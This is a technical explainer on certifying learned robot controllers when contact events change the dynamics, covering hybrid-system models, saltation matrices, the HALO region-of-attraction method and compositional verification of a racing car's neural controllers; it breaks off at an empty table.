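# Safety assurance of learned robot controllers when dynamics change at contact events

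## Contact events, learned controllers and what a safety certificate covers

A hybrid system is one whose state changes continuously for a while and then jumps, or starts to follow a different law of motion. Thermostats and gearboxes are hybrid systems. Walking robots and robot hands are too, because each contact they make or break changes the forces on them. Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010) point out in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems* that an arm moving freely through space has completely different dynamics from an arm striking an object. Control theorists have studied hybrid systems in earnest since the 1990s and have developed methods for proving that a controller keeps them stable or safe.

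Many robots now run on learned controllers. A learned controller, or policy, is a control law, usually a neural network, produced by training rather than written by hand. Any safety result for it depends on a particular set of equations of motion. Those equations change when a foot lands, a finger touches a cup or a grip slips, and the result may no longer hold. In practice, engineers need to determine whether it still holds so they know when to validate the controller again.

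### A dropped ball as a hybrid system

The textbook case is a ball that falls on a hard floor. Two numbers describe its state: the height x₁ and the velocity x₂, positive upwards. In the air, Newton's law gives

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −g,

where the prime marks a rate of change and g is the acceleration of gravity. This holds until the height reaches zero with the ball still moving down. At that instant the velocity flips and shrinks, from x₂ to −c·x₂, while the height stays at zero. Then free fall begins again. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the coefficient of restitution (though Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, give that name to c²). A ball that falls from 1 metre reaches the floor after 0.45 seconds, at 4.43 metres per second. If c is 0.8, it leaves the floor at 3.54 metres per second and climbs to 0.64 metres.

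A bouncing ball is a complete hybrid system. A mode is a condition in which one set of equations of motion holds, and the ball has only one, flight. The guard is the set of states at which a mode change occurs, here height zero and velocity downward. The reset map is the rule that gives the state just after the change from the state just before it. The mode sequence is the order in which modes follow one another, which for the ball is flight repeated. In *Robust Stability and Control for Systems That Combine Continuous-Time and Discrete-Time Dynamics*, Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel (2009) build the general case from the same parts, plus a list of which modes can follow which.

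Two details of the definition matter for robots. First, guards can overlap. If a state lies in two guard sets at once, Goebel and colleagues allow either transition, so the model has more than one possible future from that state. A robot with two feet about to touch down together is in roughly this position. Second, modes are partly the modeller's choice. *A New Solution Concept and Family of Relaxations for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2018) splits the flight of the same ball into rising and falling stretches and ends up with four modes instead of one. Someone has to write the list of modes, and they can leave something out.

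Each of the ball's flights after the first bounce lasts c times as long as the one before, so the flight times add up to a finite total. With c at 0.8 and a fall of 1 metre, the total is about 4.06 seconds, and the model fits infinitely many bounces into it. This is Zeno behaviour: infinitely many mode changes or resets in a finite time. *Experimental Verification of Stability Theory for a Planar Rigid Body* (2020) calls it generic in hybrid mechanical systems, and describes a rigid body that settles onto two contact points through an infinite series of impacts. A proof that goes from one bounce to the next cannot cover anything after the 4.06 seconds, so the usual fix is to add a mode for the ball at rest.

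### Sixteen modes for four feet

In a walking robot the guard is the height of a foot above the ground, as *Dynamic Walking* (2020) sets it out, and steady walking runs round a fixed cycle of modes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, write out the full version for a quadruped with three motors in each leg. Its configuration takes eighteen numbers, six for the body and twelve for the joints. A mode is a list of the feet on the ground, and the equations for that mode include the contact forces that hold those feet still. When another foot lands, the reset map comes from two conditions:

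M(v⁺ − v⁻) = JᵀΛ and Jv⁺ = 0.

Here v⁻ and v⁺ are the velocities before and after the impact, M is the inertia matrix, Λ collects the impulses from the ground, and J converts the robot's velocities into the velocities of the feet in contact. The second condition brings those feet to rest. The first means that the impulses stopping them act on the whole robot, so the body and the other legs change velocity too. An impact also changes the size of small errors in the state, and *Saltation Matrices* (2023) derives the matrix that describes this change. At lift-off the state doesn't jump, but one constraint disappears and the robot follows different equations from then on. A foot on the ground grips only while the sideways force on it stays below the coefficient of friction times the force pressing it down. Past that limit it enters another mode, in which it slips.

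If we ignore slipping for now, each foot of a four-legged robot is either on the ground or off it, which gives 2⁴ = 16 contact modes. *Simultaneous State Estimation and Contact Detection for Legged Robots* (2024) lists them all, from no feet down to all four. If any mode can follow any other, each change has 15 possible outcomes, so ten changes allow 15¹⁰ sequences, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹.

Many mode sequences remain even after pruning. The same work suggests neglecting the four modes with a single foot on the ground, which are unlikely in normal operation, but ten changes among the remaining 12 modes still allow 11¹⁰ sequences, about 26 billion. If only one foot could change at a time, the full set of 16 modes would allow 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, but this rule would exclude trotting, in which diagonal pairs of feet land together. Adding slipping as a third condition for each foot increases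 the number of modes from 16 to 81.

Zhang and colleagues observe that engineers who design controllers from a model mostly avoid this problem by fixing the schedule of contacts in advance. This leaves one sequence to analyse instead of half a trillion. Some methods replace the list of modes with a complementarity condition, which requires either the gap or the contact force to be zero at every instant. Learned policies, however, typically produce contact patterns that are difficult to schedule by hand, which is much of their appeal but also removes the fixed sequence on which the easier proofs depend.

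### Why training yields no certificate

Most learned controllers for legged robots are trained in simulation. The simulator computes how the robot moves under the network's commands, a reward function scores the motion (distance covered, energy used, falls), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the average score. This process takes a very large number of trials. Zhang and colleagues note that so many trials are realistic only in simulation, and that performance then suffers from the gap between simulator and hardware. Their method instead imitates a few seconds of recorded walking.

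Training can produce a very good controller without producing a certificate, which is a mathematical object that proves a stability or safety property for every state in some set, under stated assumptions. Trials visit finitely many states, and a controller with a high average score can still let the robot fall over from some states.

Training aimed directly at a certificate can still fail to produce one. Meng and Fan (2023), in *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner*, penalise a network for violating a stability condition at sampled states, and they concede that imperfect learning may leave a gap between the theoretical guarantee and the simulation results. Low penalties at the sampled states do not show that the condition holds between them. Training also establishes results only for the floor, friction and objects modelled in the simulator.

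### What each kind of certificate assumes

Within one mode, the equations of motion are x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the command. The controller computes the command from the state as u = π(x).

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion of the controlled system. If one exists, the system settles at the target. The decrease condition is (dV/dx)·f(x, π(x)) < 0, where f is the system's dynamics and π is the controller. A landing replaces f, which leaves a different inequality to check.

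The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the controlled system returns to the target or intended motion. Engineers commonly estimate it with a Lyapunov function V, taking all states where V(x) is below a level chosen so that V decreases throughout the set. This estimate usually covers only part of the true region. It assumes that the dynamics f stay the same and that the robot stays in the same contact mode as it returns.

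A barrier function h is negative at every forbidden state, and the controller keeps the robot safe by keeping h from falling below zero. One common condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh for a positive constant α, so h may shrink towards zero, more and more slowly, but cannot cross it. The condition does not require the robot to reach a target, so a robot that stands still can satisfy it. The derivative dh/dt depends on the dynamics f, and a sudden reset of the state can make h jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

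The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. For a switched system, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues define it over all the switching patterns the model admits (*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*). A reachability proof computes a set that contains the reachable set and checks that it includes no forbidden states. The proof's assumption about modes is explicit because the computation needs the list of modes, guards and reset maps as input.

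A certificate for a whole hybrid system must cover both its continuous motion and its jumps. *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (2026) does this for the bouncing ball with two functions, one proportional to the time left until the next impact and the other to the speed at that impact. The first decreases at a constant rate during flight. The second shrinks at each bounce by a factor equal to the coefficient of restitution, and it also limits how long the next flight can last. Together, these properties imply that the ball comes to rest in finite time, after infinitely many impacts. The proof requires the coefficient to stay below 1 at every bounce, so it only covers floors that meet this condition.

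### Stable modes that make an unstable system

One might hope to certify each mode separately and be done. Heemels and colleagues give a counterexample, which they take from work by Branicky in 1998. It has two modes and no jumps:

| | Equations of motion | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂, x₂′ = −100x₁ − x₂ | 10x₁² + x₂² |
| Mode 2 | x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂, x₂′ = −10x₁ − x₂ | x₁² + 10x₂² |

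In each mode alone, the state spirals into the origin, and its distance from the origin shrinks by about 18% on every turn. Each Lyapunov function in the table is a correct certificate for its own mode. But the spirals are stretched by a factor of about three, vertically in mode 1 and horizontally in mode 2.

Now suppose mode 2 holds where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and mode 1 holds elsewhere. A state that starts at (0, 1) moves out under mode 2 to about (3, 0), where mode 1 takes over and moves it out to about (0, −9). The state always follows the outward part of a spiral and switches modes before the inward part begins. After one full turn, which takes a fifth of a second if time is in seconds, it is about 82 times as far from the origin as when it started. If the two modes are swapped, the distance falls to less than a third of its previous value with every quarter turn. The two cases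 have the same equations in each mode and differ only in their guards.

There are two standard ways to guarantee stability under switching. One is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases in every mode. If one exists, the system is stable under any switching, and Shorten and colleagues report that the converse also holds for linear modes. They also give a quick test for two stable linear modes in the plane with coefficient matrices A₁ and A₂. The modes share a quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue. In Branicky's example, A₁A₂ has two negative real eigenvalues, near −100 and −9,998, so the modes share no quadratic Lyapunov function. They can't share any other kind either, because the switched system diverges.

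The other option is to switch slowly. If the system stays in each mode long enough, the decrease within the mode outweighs any increase caused by the switch. For this pair, 1.16 seconds in each mode, or nearly six turns, is enough. A robot can rarely choose when to switch, because a foot lands when it reaches the ground. Meng and Fan add that methods based on the average time between switches cannot handle jumps in the state, and hard landings produce such jumps at every step.

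Their own condition is easier to apply to contact. It requires the state after every switch to lie in the region of attraction of the mode it enters, so one has to check where each switch puts the robot but doesn't need one function for all modes.

### When the evidence stops holding

Revalidation means renewing the evidence that a controller is safe because the assumptions behind the earlier evidence no longer hold, or are no longer known to hold. A mode change does not always require it. Suppose the ball has been certified to stay below 0.7 metres after its first bounce on a floor with c = 0.8. The certified set for the next flight then consists of all states just after the bounce from which the ball rises no higher than 0.7 metres.

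Sometimes a foreseen mode change leaves the system's state inside the certified set. The existing certificate then needs no new evidence, provided that the reset map is accurate enough for the remaining margin. The ball, for example, falls from 1 metre and rebounds to 0.64 metres, which the certificate covers with a margin of 6 centimetres. The same applies to a quadruped that puts its foot down at a place and speed the analysis allowed.

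A change in dynamics can take the system outside the certified set even when the model predicts the change. When the ball is dropped from 1.2 metres, it rebounds to 0.77 metres, which is outside the set. The model contains this bounce, so an engineer can compute the violation before the ball is dropped. For a robot, such a result is usually less conclusive, because estimates of a region of attraction are cautious and a state outside the estimate may still be harmless. However, the evidence doesn't cover that state, so someone has to extend the evidence or keep the robot from reaching it.

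The remaining possibility is that the system enters a mode the model does not contain. This happens if somebody lays a small trampoline on the floor. Springs push back while the ball presses into it, and the model has no equations for that motion, no guard for touching the trampoline and no certified set for what follows. The ball returns to nearly 1 metre, but the model still predicts 0.64 metres for a fall from 1 metre, which is well within the limit. No step of the calculation fails, so to find the error somebody has to measure the real ball and notice that it rebounds faster than 3.54 metres per second.

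## Errors carried through a known sequence of impacts

Steady walking on flat ground is the easiest case for hybrid-systems methods because the robot repeats a fixed, known cycle of modes, and only its exact state is uncertain. At each footfall, that state differs slightly from the one the analysis assumed. The body may be a few millimetres too high, or the leg may swing slightly too slowly. The certificate for the next mode holds only if these errors are below some size, and the impact can enlarge them before that mode begins.

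The saltation matrix, written Ξ, converts a small error just before an impact into the error just after it.

### The cost of landing late

Suppose a robot follows a planned trajectory from mode I into mode J, while an identical robot follows a nearby path. When the planned trajectory reaches the guard, the two states differ by a small vector δx. Let g be a function that is positive before contact and zero at contact, such as the height of a foot. Let R be the reset map, and let F_I and F_J be the rates of change of the state just before and just after the event. With a learned controller, these rates include the effect of the network's command in that state. D_x and D_t denote derivatives with respect to state and time, respectively.

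Say the second robot is late. It still has the distance D_xg·δx to cover, so it lands after a delay of

δt = −D_xg·δx / (D_tg + D_xg·F_I).

During the delay it keeps moving under the old equations, by F_I·δt, and then it goes through the reset. The planned trajectory is already in the new mode and moves by F_J·δt. Once both have landed, they differ by

δx⁺ = D_xR·δx + (D_xR·F_I + D_tR − F_J)·δt.

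Substituting the delay gives δx⁺ = Ξ·δx, where

Ξ = D_xR + (F_J − D_xR·F_I − D_tR)·D_xg / (D_tg + D_xg·F_I).

A robot that lands early leads to the same formula.

The term D_xR describes how the reset changes a small difference between two states, and it would be enough on its own if both robots landed at the same instant. The fraction accounts for the difference in landing times. Its bracket compares the motion of a robot that has landed with the motion, passed through the reset, of one that has not yet landed. D_xg picks out the part of the error that affects the landing time, and the denominator is the speed of approach to the guard. D_tR and D_tg are zero for a fixed floor, but they matter for a moving surface such as a paddle.

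Some mode changes leave errors unchanged. A foot lifts off when the force on it reaches zero, so the equations of motion for the two modes agree at that instant, the state does not jump, and Ξ is the identity matrix. The same holds when a foot starts to slip, provided the friction coefficients for sticking and sliding are equal. If they differ, Ξ depends on exactly how they differ, which makes it very sensitive to modelling errors, according to *Saltation Matrices*. If a clock triggers the mode change, errors in the state do not affect its timing, and Ξ reduces to D_xR.

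### One bounce in numbers

Take the dropped ball again. Because g now denotes the guard function, let a be the acceleration of gravity, and let e be the coefficient of restitution (c in the earlier example). The ball arrives with velocity v, which is negative because it is falling. The ingredients are then

- D_xg = (1, 0), since the guard function is the height
- F_I = (v, −a) before the bounce and F_J = (−ev, −a) after it
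- D_xR, which leaves height alone and multiplies velocity by −e.

The bracket in the formula comes to (−(1 + e)v, −(1 + e)a) and the denominator is v. The saltation matrix therefore has the rows

(−e, 0) and (−(1 + e)a/v, −e).

With e = 0.5 and v = −2 metres per second, the lower-left entry is about 7.4 per second. A ball that is 1 centimetre too high just before the bounce therefore has a velocity error of about 7.4 centimetres per second just after it. This error comes entirely from timing, because the reset map's derivative has a zero in that position. The higher ball lands later, so it is still falling and speeding up while a ball at the correct height is already rising and slowing down. An exact calculation of the two flights gives 7.3 centimetres per second, close to the linear estimate.

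At v = −0.1 metres per second, the same formula gives a velocity error of about 1.5 metres per second for a 1-centimetre error. This can't be right, since neither ball moves faster than 0.45 metres per second. The formula assumes that the late ball covers its extra centimetre at a steady 0.1 metres per second, which would take 0.1 seconds. But gravity speeds it up, so it lands after 0.036 seconds and rebounds at 0.23 metres per second. By then the other ball has made all its remaining bounces and come to rest.

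The linear estimate works when a·δ/v² is much smaller than 1, where δ is the height error. The ratio is about 0.025 for the fast bounce and 9.8 for the slow one. As v approaches zero, the lower-left entry of Ξ grows without limit.

The limiting case is grazing contact, in which a trajectory touches the guard without any speed towards it. A swinging foot does this when it just brushes the floor at its lowest point. It would miss the floor if it passed slightly higher and strike it if it passed slightly lower. *Piecewise-differentiable trajectory outcomes in mechanical systems subject to unilateral constraints* (Pace and Burden, 2016) excludes grazing from its results because the time of contact need not vary differentiably with the starting state. For example, the ball takes √(2δ/a) seconds to land from rest at height δ. The slope of that function is infinite at δ = 0, so no matrix can approximate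 it there.

### A cloud of balls on a slope

Timing also affects position, even though an impact moves nothing from one place to another. In an example from *Saltation Matrices*, many balls fall onto a frictionless slope from slightly different starting points. Each loses its velocity into the slope on contact and then slides. The covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread of the balls' states in every direction, changes at the impact according to

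Σ⁺ = Ξ·Σ⁻·Ξᵀ.

Suppose the balls' positions have a spread of 1 centimetre in every direction before impact. After all the balls have landed, they lie on the slope, so their spread perpendicular to it must be zero. The saltation matrix gives this result and keeps the 1-centimetre spread along the slope. The reset map changes only velocities, so its derivative alone would keep the full centimetre in both directions, which would put some balls above the slope and others inside it.

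If friction holds each ball where it lands, the spread along the direction of flight disappears instead, because two balls travelling on the same line, one behind the other, stick at the same point. Kalman filters for robots in contact use the same covariance rule to estimate the robot's state.

A safety argument that used D_xR alone would get the robot's likely states wrong. It would overestimate the spread of positions on the slope, but in the vertical bounce it would leave out the 7.4 centimetres per second entirely.

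### From one impact to a whole stride

Between impacts, an error evolves according to the derivative of the equations of motion. Integrating that derivative over the time spent in a mode gives a flow matrix A for the mode. With a learned controller, the derivative of the network's commands with respect to the state is part of it, and software can compute this automatically if the network is smooth. For a gait with two landings per stride, multiplying the pieces in order gives

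Φ = Ξ₂·A₂·Ξ₁·A₁.

This product is the monodromy matrix, which maps a small error at the start of one stride to the error at the start of the next. Lift-offs do not change the product because their saltation matrices are the identity.

A ball can again stand in for the robot if something restores the energy it loses. Suppose the floor adds 1 metre per second to every rebound and e is still 0.5. A ball that arrives at 2 metres per second then leaves at the same speed, so it keeps repeating the same 0.41-second flight. Its flow matrix has rows (1, 0.41) and (0, 1), and its saltation matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (7.4, −0.5). Their product Φ has rows (−1, −0.41) and (7.4, 2.5).

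The entry of 2.5 means that if the ball leaves the floor 1 centimetre per second too fast, its velocity error after the next bounce is 2.5 centimetres per second. Of this, 2 centimetres per second arise because the ball is now about two thousandths of a second late, and the remaining 0.5 is the actual change in its rebound speed. The eigenvalues of Φ separate the two effects. One is 1, because a late ball stays late, and the other is 0.5, because the error in speed halves with every bounce.

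The Poincaré map leaves out the lateness because it records the state only at a chosen event in each cycle, such as the instant before a foot lands. It gives each recorded state as a function of the previous one. For this ball, it takes an arrival speed s to 0.5s + 1, so a starting speed of 3 metres per second becomes 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, approaching 2. The derivative of the map is 0.5, which matches the second eigenvalue of Φ. The two methods agree in this way for any system whose equations don't depend explicitly on time, except that Φ has an extra eigenvalue of 1 for shifts along the cycle.

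If every eigenvalue of the Poincaré map's derivative has magnitude below 1, the gait is asymptotically stable, so sufficiently small errors die out over repeated strides. The standard theorem requires the controlled equations of motion and the reset map to be continuously differentiable, and the state after a landing must not already lie on the guard. The theorem does not specify how small the errors must be. Errors can also grow for several strides before they shrink, and a robot may fall in the meantime. This matters especially for a short manoeuvre such as a jump, which may end before the errors shrink.

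### HALO and the walking humanoid

An eigenvalue test therefore needs to be paired with a region of attraction, which is very hard to compute directly for a humanoid with dozens of state variables. *HALO* (Werner, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) learns a much smaller model of the gait and computes the region in that model. It applies the method to three systems, each controlled by a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

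| | Paddle and ball | Planar hopper | Unitree G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the policy | Keep the ball at a set height | Hold a forward speed | Hold a forward speed |
| Numbers in the full state | 4 | 8 | 59 |
| Numbers in the reduced state | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training sequences | 40,960 | 81,920 | 108,403 |
| Impacts per sequence | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The method saves the state just before each impact in simulated runs. One network, the encoder, compresses this state into a few numbers z, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the full state from them. A third network, a learned Poincaré map, predicts z at the next impact. All three train together with a loss that penalises poor reconstruction, poor prediction of the next impact, and errors that build up when the third network predicts a whole sequence from the sequence's first state.

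Compression can work because a stable gait damps most errors quickly. In a linear system, one can keep the directions in which errors grow or persist and drop those in which they decay. Werner and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear gaits by assuming that the robot's states settle onto a low-dimensional surface and that a state on the surface remains on it after each step. The reduced state then only has to describe a position on the surface.

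The region of attraction comes from a Lyapunov function in the reduced space. Taking Q as the derivative of the learned map at the steady gait, and shifting coordinates so that the steady gait sits at z = 0, they solve

QᵀPQ − P + I = 0

for the matrix P and use V(z) = zᵀPz. A random search then looks for the largest level of V below which V never increases from one impact to the next. The resulting set is an ellipsoid around the steady gait, and the decoder translates it into states of the full robot.

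To test the ellipsoids, Werner and colleagues drew 2,000 points from inside, decoded them and simulated the robot from each. They report that 99.9 ± 0.1% of these starts were stable. They also laid a regular grid over a box as wide as the ellipsoid's longest axis, and on the G1 only 75.6 ± 10.1% of those starts were stable. The ellipsoid is a more cautious and much more accurate estimate of the stable region than the box.

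This is strong evidence that the reduced model captures something real about the gait, but it is not a certificate. At 99.9%, about two starts in 2,000 fail, whereas a true region of attraction contains no failures. The test also counted a start as stable if the robot's height stayed above a threshold for 150 steps of the run, which is weaker than returning to the intended gait. The random search checks V only at the points it visits, the same gap Meng and Fan acknowledge in their training.

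The theorem that extends stability from the reduced model to the full robot assumes that the encoder and decoder lose no information on the surface, but trained networks only come close to this. The theorem also covers only states on the surface. A shove can knock the robot off it, and stability then depends on the robot returning fast enough, which Werner and colleagues assume without proof. The sampled test can't check this assumption because the decoder produced all of its starting states.

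Two details of the humanoid experiment limit the result further. The policy reads a gait clock and its own last command, but the 59 numbers include neither, so strictly speaking they don't determine the next footfall by themselves. Before training, Werner and colleagues also removed impacts in which the contact slid or chattered. This gives the networks cleaner data, but the reduced model doesn't represent a slipping foot. They compared the model's predictions with nine steps of a real G1, but tested the region of attraction in simulation.

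### Comparing the error with the margin

With a saltation matrix and a certified set for the next mode, an engineer can calculate in advance whether the error after an impact could exceed what the certificate tolerates. Suppose the certificate for the flight after the bounce tolerates velocity errors of up to 5 centimetres per second, and a camera measures the ball's height to within 1 centimetre. If the ball arrives at 2 metres per second, the possible error after the bounce is 7.4 centimetres per second, so the engineer would need to extend the certificate or use a more accurate camera. At 3 metres per second, the possible error falls to 4.9 centimetres per second, just within the certified limit.

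The same comparison applies at each landing of a gait, with a region of attraction like HALO's as the margin. Retraining the policy requires a new calculation even if the robot and the floor stay the same, because the new network changes the flow matrices and the Poincaré map. A new floor can also require a new calculation, because it can change the reset map.

The basic matrix carries errors in the state, but the model's parameters may also be wrong. If the true coefficient of restitution, e, is 0.4 instead of 0.5, a ball arriving at 2 metres per second rebounds 20 centimetres per second slower than the model predicts, which is a bigger error than the one from the camera. Engineers can include this error by treating e as a third state variable that never changes, but only if they already suspect that e may be wrong.

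A more basic limit is that Ξ describes only neighbouring trajectories that make the same contacts in the same order as the planned one. If the plan has the left foot landing next, the calculation includes a matrix for that landing but none for a toe catching a cable on the way. The eigenvalues of Φ therefore stay inside the unit circle even if there is a cable on the floor. HALO has the same limit because of its data.

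### Two feet landing together

The order of impacts can be uncertain even when the robot meets no unexpected obstacle. In a trot, a tiny error determines which foot of a diagonal pair lands first. With rigid legs, a change in that order can abruptly change the outcome.

Suppose a rigid body falls flat onto two feet at 1 metre per second, and each foot stops when it lands, without bouncing. The body's mass is distributed so that an impact on one foot changes the other foot's velocity by half as much, in the same direction. If both feet land together, both stop. If the left foot lands slightly earlier, it stops and the right foot slows to 0.5 metres per second. The right foot then lands, and its impact sends the left foot back up at 0.25 metres per second. If the right foot lands first, the right foot comes back up instead. The result is the same whether the gap between landings is a hundredth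 of a second or a millionth, so an arbitrarily small error before landing can produce a velocity error of 0.25 metres per second afterwards.

Pace and Burden point to a model of a rigid-legged quadruped in which this happens. The model has three similar trotting gaits, which differ in whether the two feet land together or one after the other. The gait with simultaneous landing is unstable. The discontinuity disappears if an impact at one foot does not change the velocity of the other, which designers can achieve by putting enough springs between the legs and the body.

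When two feet land at almost the same time, the outcome may vary continuously with the starting state but can still have a kink at the simultaneous landing. An error that makes the left foot land first might shrink by half, while an equal error in the opposite direction shrinks by only a fifth. No single matrix can describe both, so the Bouligand derivative uses a different matrix for each order of landing, and the direction of the error determines which one applies. *Event-Selected Vector Field Discontinuities Yield Piecewise-Differentiable Flows* (Burden, Sastry and colleagues, 2014) constructs each of these matrices by multiplying the saltation matrices for that order. Neighbouring matrices give the same result for errors on the boundary between them, so the approximation is continuous. The paper assumes that forces change suddenly at contact but the state does not jump, which suits soft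 legs better than rigid ones.

Burden and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for a repeated motion that passes through such a point to be stable. The robot may land left foot first on one stride and right foot first on the next, so checking the eigenvalues of each matrix separately is not enough. Alternating between the matrices can enlarge errors, as in Branicky's example, unless all of them shrink errors under one common measure of size.

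When a robot's feet are planned to land together, errors can make them land in different orders. Two feet have two possible orders, and four have 24. *Computing the Bouligand derivative of a class of piecewise-differentiable flows* (Burden and Revzen, 2016) gives an algorithm that divides the possible errors into regions and assigns a linear map to each. The regions cover every possible order of the planned contacts, but they don't cover unplanned contacts.

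## One learned controller for each mode with a check at every hand-over

A robot whose contacts can occur in many orders needs a safety argument that does not depend on a particular order. One way to build this argument is to train a separate controller for each mode, prove that each controller works from a certain set of starting states, and check that every mode change puts the robot into the next controller's starting set. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) developed this method for neural networks in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* and tried it on a simulated racing car.

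The logic comes from program verification. A pre-condition states what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a post-condition states what is true afterwards. If each post-condition implies the pre-condition of whatever runs next, the pieces can run in any permitted order.

### The hand-over rule

For a mode q, the pre-region P_q is the set of states in which the robot may enter the mode, and the post-region E_q is the set of states in which it may leave. Let R be the reset map for the change from q to a following mode q′. The method rests on two conditions:

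- From every state in P_q, the controlled robot reaches E_q without passing through an unsafe state and without meeting a guard on the way.
- R(E_q) ⊆ P_q′ for every mode q′ that can follow q.

The second condition, the hand-over rule, requires every state in R(E_q) to lie inside the set certified for the next mode. R(E_q) is the set of states that the reset map produces from the states in E_q.

If the robot starts in a pre-region, the first condition ensures that it safely reaches a post-region, and the second ensures that it then enters another pre-region, where the same reasoning applies again. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the robot therefore stays safe and keeps completing one mode after another. They exclude Zeno behaviour, so their proof does not cover a ball that bounces to rest on a hard floor.

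Each pair of modes needs only one check, so a quadruped with 16 contact modes needs at most 16 × 15 = 240 checks, even though there are 5.8 × 10¹¹ possible sequences of ten mode changes. The order of contacts therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance, as long as the model lists every contact. However, before the next contact, each controller has to bring the robot into a set of states from which any possible next controller can take over. A foot that lands early, while the state is still outside E_q, violates the first condition.

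The rule compares states at the moment of the mode change, regardless of when it happens, so a late landing needs no correction of the kind the saltation matrix makes unless the controller follows a clock. Uncertainty in the reset map, however, can make the check fail. Suppose a ball reaches the floor at 4.3 to 4.5 metres per second, and its next flight is certified for rebounds of up to 0.7 metres, which limits its speed on leaving the floor to 3.71 metres per second. The check passes if the coefficient of restitution lies between 0.78 and 0.82, because the ball then leaves at 3.35 to 3.69 metres per second. It fails if the coefficient can be as high as 0.83, which raises the top speed to 3.74 metres per second.

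### A landing at 2.3 metres per second

A hopping robot might use one controller for push-off and flight and another for landing. Its leg is light and springy, so touchdown does not suddenly change the body's speed. The landing controller is certified for touchdown speeds of 1.5 to 2.2 metres per second. An analysis of the first controller shows that the robot can touch down at 1.8 to 2.3 metres per second.

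The hand-over check fails only for arrival speeds between 2.2 and 2.3 metres per second. The robot reaches those speeds when it falls about 2 centimetres further than the certificate allows for. The existing evidence still covers the other four fifths of the range of arrival speeds, so the engineer can rerun the landing proof for only those where the check fails.

If the landing controller brings those faster arrivals into its existing post-region, nothing else needs checking. If they end outside it, the engineer has to enlarge the post-region and check the next hand-over too. In a repeating gait, each enlargement can force another, because a faster landing may lead to a higher hop and a still faster landing. The engineer can instead retrain the push-off so that the robot hops lower. The landing certificate then remains valid, but the push-off needs a new proof.

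The same subtraction works for real robots, whose state has more than one number. If the arrival set and the certified set are both boxes in n dimensions, the part of the arrival set that needs new evidence splits into at most 2n smaller boxes.

### Five kinds of track segment

The racing car in the case study is a model of the F1/10, a small autonomous car. Its state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and a network sets the steering ten times a second. The track is 1.5 metres wide and has five types of segment, each treated as a mode: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. Any segment can follow any other.

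When the car enters a new segment, the reset map only restarts the coordinates at the beginning of that segment, and no physical quantity jumps. Ivanov and colleagues therefore know the map exactly and can check the hand-over rule with a quick linear program. In a legged robot, the velocities after an impact depend on the inertia matrix, which changes with posture, so the check would need a bound on the reset map over all postures in the post-region.

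Ivanov and colleagues trained one network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree right turns. They mirrored these for left turns and used the 90-degree network on straights. One version of the car uses its exact state, and the other uses only 21 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). Each network has two hidden layers. The exact-state networks have 16 neurons per layer, and the LiDAR networks have 64 according to the main text but 32 according to an appendix. For comparison, they trained single networks of up to 256 neurons per layer on a whole track, and none completed a safe lap.

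An algorithm proposes the pre-regions and post-regions. It starts with small boxes and simulates the car from random states inside them. When a simulated car leaves one box and arrives outside the next, the algorithm enlarges the next box to include the arrival state. It fails if a box would have to include a starting state that led to a crash. The simulations only suggest the regions, and a tool called Verisig then provides the proof.

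Verisig describes the network as a hybrid system, the same mathematical form it uses for the car. It can do this because the tanh function in each neuron satisfies a simple differential equation, y′ = 1 − y². A second program, Flow*, then estimates the reachable set of the combined system. The estimate is always somewhat too large, and the excess grows with time, so Ivanov and colleagues divide the pre-region into small pieces and verify each one separately.

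With exact state readings, the two right turns and the straight took about four hours of computing in total. With LiDAR, each turn needed 1,000 pieces, and the average time per piece ranged from 5.8 to 12.2 hours depending on the turn. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece occupies one core. About 5% of that time was spent on the networks.

Most of the verification time comes from a short delay. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the car can be 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller responds. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough and the total fell to about 210 hours. A legged robot has the same problem because its controller also detects a landing slightly after it happens.

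Ivanov and colleagues repeated the procedure three or four times with different reward functions before they could verify a controller. The proof holds only if the LiDAR car enters each segment within a strip about 8 centimetres wide, with its heading inside a range of about 0.4 degrees and its speed at exactly 2.4 metres per second. A physical car could not hold its speed that precisely, so the proof applies to the simulated car.

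### When the mode predictor is wrong

The LiDAR car has to infer which segment it is in. A sharp turn can look like a straight segment until the corner comes within the scanner's 5-metre range. One network predicts the segment, and an exit detector for that segment runs at every step until it detects that the car has left. The exit detectors also learn to signal an exit for scans from the start of other segments, so a wrong prediction should trigger a new one a tenth of a second later.

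Ivanov and colleagues' proof for each mode covers every controller that the predictor might select, without assuming that any of these predictions are correct. Each possible selection becomes a separate branch of the calculation. Some pieces of the 120-degree turns had more than 70 branches, partly because laser rays could hit different walls, and took over 60 hours to verify. In simulation, the predictor sometimes chose the wrong segment, mostly far from the turn. These errors are harmless when the wrong controller still keeps the car in the middle of the track.

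Mispredicting the contact mode leaves less room for error, because a legged robot can tip within one step if its controller pushes off before the foot reaches the ground. The proof also covers only cases where the predictor mistakes one listed mode for another. In an unlisted 60-degree bend, the predictor would still output one of the five listed segments, and no certificate would apply.

### What has to be checked again

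The division into modes makes revalidation local. A change to one part of the system reopens only the conditions that mention it:

| Change | Proofs to repeat within modes | Hand-overs to check again |
|---|---|---|
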